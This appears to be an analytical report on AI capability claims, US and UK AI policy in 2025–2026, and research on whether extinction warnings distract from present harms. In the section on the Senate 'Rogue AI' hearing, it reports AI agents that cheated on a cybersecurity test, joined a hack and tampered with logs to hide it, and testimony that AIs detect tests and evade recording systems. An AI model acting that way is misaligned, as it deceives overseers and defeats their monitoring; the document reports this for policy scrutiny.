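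Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's share prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as routine. In his view, it plays down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz is very worried about extinction, so his standard for candour is high. Even so, a prospectus would be a natural place to use fear of AI if it attracted investors, and his reading suggests that Anthropic expected them to respond better to ordinary business prospects than to doom. It also supports the criticism that the company is more alarming in public than in front of shareholders.

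Others in the industry seem to think that warnings hurt sales. Amodei writes that it has become popular in AI circles to say the technology needs "better marketing", an idea he rejects. If the people saying this thought the warnings were good advertising, they would have little reason to complain about them.

The unflattering facts that companies publish are also evidence against the charge, but some are stronger evidence than others. Companies must by law list the main risks in a prospectus, so a frightening paragraph there is weak evidence of their motives. Anthropic's 4.4% figure for Firefox attacks is stronger evidence because it made the company's own headline result less impressive.

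Some of Amodei's proposals for regulation would be costly for Anthropic. He wants outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and the government to have the power to block models that fail. These rules would apply to Anthropic's best products. The US government already forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks in June 2026. Some of his other proposals would help the company, such as tighter limits on selling chips to China, where several of its competitors are based.

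A company can call for a slowdown without slowing down itself. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeals for slower progress with his company's growing speed. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That may be a sensible position for a company in a race, but it doesn't require Anthropic to change anything until the others agree.

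The evidence fits sincere warnings with some commercial benefit better than it fits a sales campaign.

### Claims that regulators have punished

American regulators have acted against false claims about AI, made mostly by small companies. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. That September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced five cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had claimed its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, when independent testing found it was right 53% of the time on general writing.

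The largest sums were in a criminal case against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They allege he told investors that AI completed the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were making them by hand.

In all of these cases, investigators could compare a claim with what the product did at the time. They can't do that with a forecast for 2035, so companies take the least risk when they make their most ambitious promises.

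Shareholders who lose money can sue over a material falsehood in a prospectus, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, even a sincere opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. That ruling could apply to Anthropic's statement that it expects to double the pace of AI progress, and a court could order the company to produce the forecasts behind it.

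## How the curve reaches legislators and governments

A claim that AI is improving fast doesn't determine what a government should do about it. Altman has given senators opposite advice at different times. In 2023 he proposed an agency that would license powerful AI systems. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (Mowshowitz) reproduces a commentary saying that two years later he told another Senate hearing it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. By September 2026 he agreed with Amodei and Musk that companies needed to "pace the frontier", according to *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). AI kept improving throughout, so the trend alone can't explain why his advice changed. Mowshowitz guesses that in 2025 Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

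In 2026, American politicians cited the speed of AI progress as a reason to build faster than China, to test models before release, or to stop development altogether. Each policy also depends on assumptions that a capability chart can't establish. Building faster makes sense if China won't slow down and losing the lead would be worse than an accident. Testing makes sense if it can reveal a danger in time. Stopping makes sense if testing can't do that and other countries would stop too.

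### Sanders moves from data centres to superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was probably the first member of Congress to back a national halt to data centre construction. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he cited the effects of unregulated AI on jobs and children's development when he backed the halt in December 2025. In February he praised local officials who were worried about land, water and electricity costs, but added in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the environment was not the only concern.

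On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose that halt until national safeguards covered product safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity prices and the environment. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders calls the "scale, scope and speed" of the change unprecedented and says Congress is far behind. Ocasio-Cortez cites surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. The speed of change made the matter urgent, but many of the problems the bill was meant to fix already existed. Compliance would also be easier to check than under many AI rules, because an inspector can see whether someone is building a data centre without measuring what any model can do.

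Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the proposed moratorium on AI data centers "idiocy" the same day (Axios, *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*, 2026). He said a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker" (NOTUS, *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*) and that nobody could stuff the genie back into the bottle (Deseret News, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called the proposal "a complete capitulation" (The Washington Times, 2026).

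The bill partly anticipated the objection about China. It would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to buy American chips but wouldn't stop them from using Chinese ones. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, later questioned the assumption behind the objection, asking why a country that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That is a good answer to the fear that China will be reckless, but it is less convincing on whether China will move faster, since a government can control how people use AI and still develop it quickly.

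In July, Warner introduced a legislative package that included mandatory pre-release safety tests, minimum standards for data centres and a fund for displaced workers (Belmore, 2026, *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers*). He and Sanders disagreed about stopping, but both wanted to address some present harms.

In September Sanders went further and, with Representative Greg Casar, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders argued that if company leaders admitted they were losing control of a dangerous technology, it was irresponsible to let them make it more advanced, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He also cited the Hugging Face hack. The Next Web's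 *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported that he invited the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the group behind the famous chart, to brief senators privately on 16 September.

The ban covers more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Many people would call that AGI. On the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might already qualify as AGI. If the bill became law, someone would soon have to decide which tests count and how many tasks make a broad range, and researchers don't agree on either.

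Bender, Hanna and the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal objected that Sanders had taken up the wrong risk. His two bills partly support this objection. The main provisions of the September bill cover dangerous capabilities, the new agency, penalties and international agreements. They do not address jobs, electricity prices or deepfakes, which were prominent in March. But the March announcement had also warned of "an AI that destroys the planet", so he was already worried about both kinds of harm. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the September bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and the March moratorium had little chance either. The change of emphasis therefore probably did not prevent any legislation that would have helped people harmed by AI today, though they may have lost some of a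 prominent ally's attention.

### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that Warner's genie image had already appeared in the "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She studied all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of one to six lines and grouped the passages into themes. This method, thematic analysis, can show which ideas recur and how people express them. But Leach reports no passage counts and no check by a second reader, so her study can't show how common each idea was.

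She identifies three recurring ideas: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. Legislators sometimes repeated claims without their caveats. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also told a hearing that he didn't think a pause was "going to happen". Two of the three witnesses there, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter asking for one.

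According to Leach, this talk pushed aside harms such as automated scams against older people, pollution near Black communities, discrimination and energy use. Speakers also rarely asked who would receive the promised benefits. Still, two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the subcommittee did spend time on existing uses of AI. Her evidence is mostly about promises rather than fear of catastrophe, so it is more relevant to AI Now's complaint about AGI talk than to the claim that extinction warnings are a distraction.

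Leach writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and puts the number at ten of 16. Her own list of 21 people is less lopsided, though industry is still the largest group. She classifies eight people as industry alone, three as both industry and research, and two as former industry employees.

It is also hard to show that the senators got these ideas from the industry. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker invoking "the same metaphor", but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. She also presents Chris Coons's concern about Chinese values in AI as something senators took up from industry, but Coons spoke at the first hearing too, before two of the four executives she quotes on the subject had testified. The senators might have heard the ideas from other executives,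 or both groups might have absorbed them from decades of talk about the internet and China.

A stronger test would compare senators' views before and after the hearings, or compare committees that heard different witnesses. Even without such a test, the transcripts show that both senators and witnesses treated a halt as unrealistic. Not everyone still held that belief three years later, when members of Congress were proposing to block models, pause development and ban superintelligence.

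### Two witnesses on the same hack

On 30 September 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing called *Rogue AI* (2026). The witnesses included Chris Painter, the president of METR, and Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027. Both discussed the Hugging Face hack, but Painter concentrated on what had happened and Kokotajlo on what might happen next.

Painter's written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), opened with the need for reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" rather than with METR's curve. He told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in a hack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it,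 partly by interfering with logs.

Kokotajlo used the hack as a small example of a larger danger. He estimated that the "swarm" numbered about a thousand and said automated AI research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger. He guessed there was a 50% chance of such automation by the end of 2028. He argued that misbehaviour would be harder to notice by then, because AIs increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking the systems that record what they do.

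Painter's account is easier to check than Kokotajlo's forecast, but one incident can't show how often agents behave this way or whether the problem is growing. Kokotajlo said there were several rogue swarms and that OpenAI let METR investigate only one, for six days on its premises. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies leave many incidents unreported. Nobody can check Kokotajlo's forecast before Congress would have to act on it. Both witnesses' evidence therefore supports making companies disclose more, as Kokotajlo recommended.

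Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing company Apollo Research, combined the two approaches. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he notes that Claude made the code for training a small model run three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a striking gain on a single task, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at others. He also called the recent incidents "warning shots".

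Kokotajlo wanted the government to intervene so that OpenAI and Anthropic would spend less of their compute on AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half. He said the trend lines of progress towards automated research would then bend downwards, so people could use the curve to check whether the companies had really slowed down.

However, a single cut in the share of compute used for research would slow growth only temporarily. Going from 50% to 10% leaves a company with a fifth of its research compute. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, it regains the old amount in about 14 months, since 4^1.16 is about 5. Its research compute then keeps growing at the old rate, about 14 months behind the original path. Growth would slow permanently only if the share kept shrinking or total compute grew more slowly. Outsiders would also need the companies' internal data to draw the trend lines.

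Much of the other advice at the hearing did not depend on a forecast. The chairman, Josh Hawley, summarised his view of liability with "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing laws on negligence and unfair practices might cover some incidents, and urged Congress to consider strict liability (liability without proof of fault) when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attacker who used AI to try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

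These remedies resemble what Gebru and other critics of doom talk recommend, even though they came up at a hearing about rogue AI. The two camps can agree more easily on how to respond to an incident than to a forecast, because both can want a company to pay for the damage even if they disagree about what its models will do in 2028.

### What Washington did and proposed in 2026

The first major federal steps of the year came in June, before the Hugging Face hack. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions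 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders could hardly judge which capabilities worried officials.

Incidents played a larger part after that. On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters (2026). Six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. Bills usually take longer than a few days to write, so the hack may have affected the timing of these proposals more than their content.

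In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating the bipartisan safety bill that later stalled. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, linked Congress's interest to autonomous cyberattacks. OpenAI also wanted national rules, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited "a new chapter in AI capabilities" as the reason, Semafor reported. In November, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) that automated AI research was urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. It proposed starting with a special committee, a far milder step than a ban.

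By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

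The table gives a rough classification of the year's measures, since most of them had more than one motive.

| Measure | Main grounds | Does it cover present harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium bill, March | Speed of change and harms already happening | Yes |
| Executive order and Anthropic withdrawal, June | Particular advanced models | Not mainly |
| Kill switch and audit bills, July | The Hugging Face hack, at least in timing | Security failures |
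| Warner's package, July | Model safety, data centres and jobs | Yes |
| Superintelligence ban, September | Expected capability, executives' warnings and the hack | Little |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Dangerous capabilities of new models | Not mainly |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capability and unintended actions | Partly, through liability |

Few of these measures depend on a particular doubling time, though faster growth would force regulators to update their tests more often. The SAFE AI Act is the exception, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need an agreed measure of growth. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so one reasonable analysis could put a company well within the limit while another put it far over. Most of the act's measures would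 also take 18 months to start, long enough for task length to double five times at METR's recent rate.

### Whether present harms lose out in government

Critics fear that attention to future AI crowds out other problems, which then lose attention, money or legislative time. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" in government. They argue that prominent initiatives such as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes, even though researchers had documented a wide range of harms.

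Their evidence for the first half of that comparison is solid. They reviewed 167 papers, found by following references and searching a database, and sorted the harms into 14 categories. But they didn't code the governments' documents in the same way, so they measured only one side of the gap. The declaration countries signed at the British summit did mention bias, privacy and fairness before discussing the most advanced models. A proper test would measure how much space, money and staff each kind of harm received. The paper also blames private interests and geopolitics, so talk of catastrophe might result from governments' priorities as well as shape them.

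The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a remit that ran from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The government thus dropped bias, a present harm, as a focus but kept catastrophic dangers such as chemical and biological weapons.

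The same announcement gave the institute a team on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. That harm was already happening, so the new remit distinguished security from social harm more than future harms from present ones. Fear of runaway AI is also unlikely to have caused the change. Ministers presented it as part of a plan for economic growth, and it came days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

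The word "safety" can narrow what officials look for. *AI Safety* (2024) warned that if a safety remit doesn't require transparency, structural harm that is hard to see can pass as safe. The research that officials draw on has a similar gap. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that none named Black communities and more than a third described no harm at all. Most of the papers concentrated on what models do, such as giving forbidden answers, rather than on who gets hurt. Catastrophic harm was rare in them too, so a focus on catastrophe doesn't appear to explain the gap.

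A good deal of evidence suggests that governments can deal with both kinds of harm. On 14 October 2026, two weeks after the hearing on rogue AI, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users. The suits concern a product people already use, and they went ahead during a period of great alarm about future AI. They are weaker evidence about Congress, because state lawsuits don't take up senators' hearing time.

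Congress and the state legislatures have also acted on existing uses of AI. Cruz and Klobuchar, who worked on the 2026 safety bill, had earlier sponsored the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. In autumn 2025, California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and, two weeks later, another on companion chatbots and suicide. Legislators also hear from critics of the industry, such as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute (2026), who told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 about the risks the AI industry poses to the economy and the public.

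The available counts point the same way but are crude. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that American states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023, the year warnings of extinction became front-page news. Few of the 2024 laws can have been about catastrophic risk, since California's governor vetoed the best-known bill on it that year. But a count gives a ban on one kind of deepfake the same weight as a whole regulatory system, and it doesn't show whether anyone enforces the laws. Budgets and staff numbers for each type of harm would be better evidence, but governments rarely break down their AI spending that way.

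## Whether talk of runaway AI crowds out concern about present harms

Crowding out is easier to test on individuals than on governments. Researchers can have one group read alarming articles about AI and another read nothing, then compare how much each group worries about biased decisions or lost jobs. If fear of catastrophe pushes those worries aside, they should be weaker in the group that read the articles.

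### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three tests of this kind in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Each test used new participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

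Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits on up to three measures: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group.

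| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
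| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a change this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and without it a few would probably look significant by luck.

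The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Six of the seven estimates show more concern, although only one of the seven is statistically significant.

The exception is the May result for impact, which the distraction argument predicts and which only just misses the threshold. The June experiment did not reproduce it. June's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out all but a small fall. But the two experiments differed. Half the people in May were British, and each rated one statement per category, while in June everyone rated all the statements. A crude average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could well be chance.

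The impact question is also hard to interpret. In June, participants rated the impact of an AI catastrophe about the same as that of present harms. Anyone who pictured human extinction would presumably have rated the catastrophe higher, so some may not have taken the question literally.

The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more cautiously that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that debate about long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The other main finding is clearer. People thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely, even after reading about catastrophe.

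### What five headlines can't settle

Participants read for a few minutes and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines do. The control group had also been exposed to these headlines before the experiments, since by February 2024 newspapers had been carrying warnings of extinction for most of a year. If that coverage had already reduced concern about bias, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

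Separate ratings also don't force participants to choose between risks. A participant can give both bias and extinction an eight, whereas crowding out happens because attention is scarce. The February and May experiments asked people to rank the risks, which comes closer to a real trade-off, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

The experiments measured individual opinion, not the behaviour of newsrooms, funders or regulators. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions are distracted. No other team appears to have published a replication or a formal reply.

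Critics continue to argue that talk of runaway AI draws institutions' attention away from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis primarily an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in their literature review *AI going rogue*, record the charge that bills framed around extinction steered American debate away from present harms. A survey of the public can't refute these claims, but to support them the critics would need evidence of what companies and legislators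 would otherwise have done.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society slowly, once argued that talk of runaway AI distracts from present harms. After the paper came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks such talk has distracted neither the public nor the groups that lobby on policy. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate.

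Longer exposure can shift opinion about catastrophe much further than five headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion on the subject. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject beforehand moved most. The audience was unusual, since its members had chosen to come and began at 50%, while the median machine-learning researcher in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite gave 5%. The results show that people can be persuaded about catastrophic risk, but they don't show that this worry replaced concern about present harms, because none of the reported shifts is about present harms.

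An experiment suggests that worry about one harm from AI can spread to its other effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans short texts on AI's effect on the environment, or no text. Those who read about its energy use and emissions rated its environmental effect 29 points lower on a scale from −100 to 100, and its effect on humanity in general 10.5 points lower. A text on how AI saves energy in buildings left views about humanity unchanged, but it did make people more willing to pay for a chatbot, a very different product. Brodeur and colleagues think people group these technologies together under the label "AI". Emily Bender complains about this confusion, but it also makes crowding out less likely, because someone who hears that AI is harmful in one way seems readier to believe that it is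 harmful in others.

Campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from their own tests of messages, that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. One barrier they list is that people are bad at imagining exponential growth.

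### What a steep curve does to its reader

Psychologists have studied that barrier for half a century. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series shown as numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to answer with less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

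With METR's chart, at the recent pace, a reader who guessed a tenth of the true value would be about a year behind.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to think of the virus as spreading linearly. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) reports that a warning about this mistake helped, unlike in 1975, and that people who received it became more supportive of social distancing. Teaching people to read a curve can change what they want done, at least when the curve shows the spread of a disease that is already killing people.

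Experiments on the choice of axis are less consistent, as the pandemic studies described earlier show. Of these, the study by Romano and colleagues found the largest problem with logarithmic charts. About 84% of people who saw deaths on a linear axis could correctly say which week had more deaths, compared with 41% of those who saw a logarithmic axis. A campaigner who wants the public to understand a chart therefore has a good reason to choose the linear version, even though its bend is misleading.

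The bend in the chart may alarm readers, but they may also expect too little, because people tend to extend curves too flatly. Which effect is stronger probably depends on where the line stops. If it stops at the present, readers have to extrapolate and will tend to guess low. If it continues into the future as a dotted line, as in many forecasts, they only have to decide whether to believe it.

The pandemic research may not apply to AI, however. A chart of deaths shows harm directly, while a chart of task length shows a capability that could be good or bad. Readers have to infer for themselves that "AI can do longer tasks" means "AI will put me out of work" or "AI will kill us". Two people can therefore read the same chart correctly, and one may see a business opportunity while the other sees a reason to protest.

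Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers show people AI capability data on a linear axis, on a logarithmic axis or in words, and then ask about both kinds of harm. To measure crowding out, the researchers should also have people divide a fixed budget between the two, and ask again some weeks later. They would need roughly 5,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points, judging by the June experiment, in which the impact estimate had a standard error of about 0.15 points with about 1,200 people per group.

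### What the polls of 2026 show

Without such an experiment, people often turn to opinion polls. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in all five.

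People also worry about AI in everyday life. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* cites Pew Research Center surveys. In June 2025, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

These figures suggest that concern about survival has not driven out all other concerns. But they can't rule out a weaker effect, because no poll shows how worried people would be about discrimination or jobs if nobody talked about extinction. Polls that ask about one worry at a time also don't show which worry matters more to people. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about human survival while thinking the danger remote, which is roughly how Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it.

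The polls are even weaker evidence about the effect of charts. Most respondents have probably never seen METR's graph, and they had plenty of other reasons to worry in 2026, from the Hugging Face hack to job cuts and the lawsuits over chatbots. A person who thinks AI is moving "too fast" may have any of these in mind. Worry could also lead to exposure to charts, since people who are already worried are more likely to seek out and share alarming ones.

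Differences between countries suggest other causes as well. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Anyone with an internet connection can see the same capability curves. Exposure to them may differ by region, but so do economic growth, trust in government and experience with earlier technology, any of which could matter more.

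### Searches, followers and front pages

Talk of extinction surged in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause, and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. That December, Erich Grunewald made the most thorough early attempt to examine with evidence whether the surge had hurt people who work on present harms. He published it as *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who worry about catastrophic risk. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to that group than to those focused on present harms.

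He used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. The table gives some results in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary. The last column shows the simple change in searches after the spring of 2023.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk | Change after spring 2023 |
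|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 (−0.13 to 0.29) | +0.9 |

Most of the effects Grunewald estimated were too small to distinguish from zero. The rest were a mix of increases and decreases, and the estimates often ran opposite to the actual changes in searches. In his model, talk of extinction reduced searches for copyright, even though those rose more than any others in the table, and increased searches for Bender, even though those fell slightly. The model also assumes that nothing apart from general interest in AI moved both series at once, which is unlikely, since a Senate hearing or a new lawsuit could easily have done so. Grunewald rightly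 calls this part of the evidence weak.

Most of his other indicators showed no sign of crowding out. Well-known critics such as Bender and Narayanan gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during and after the surge as before it. Funders also kept giving. The Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost work. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, however, three of the four roundtables about risks were on subjects related to existential risk. He thought this was some evidence of crowding out, but noted that a summit of governments will tend to choose dangers that cross borders.

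He also examined a popular comparison with environmentalism, where few people complain that climate change distracts from bird deaths or dirty air. He found the comparison less helpful than its users suppose, because a large group of people care about AI's current harms but dismiss its future ones, while hardly anyone takes that view of environmental damage.

Several of these indicators no longer hold. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit a few weeks later, though neither change seems to have been driven by people who fear extinction. Grunewald's results show that a few months of doomsday talk did no visible damage to the critics in 2023, but the alarm of 2026 has been louder and has led to bills in Congress. Grunewald came to doubt that the question was worth much effort, because people who agreed on the size of each risk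 would have little left to argue about.

News coverage would be a better test than search data, but researchers have mostly studied what AI stories are about, not what they displace. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 British articles. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and about a third of the sources came from industry. The study was published years before extinction became front-page news, so it supports the complaint about companies' promises better than the complaint about doom. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often raises existential themes.

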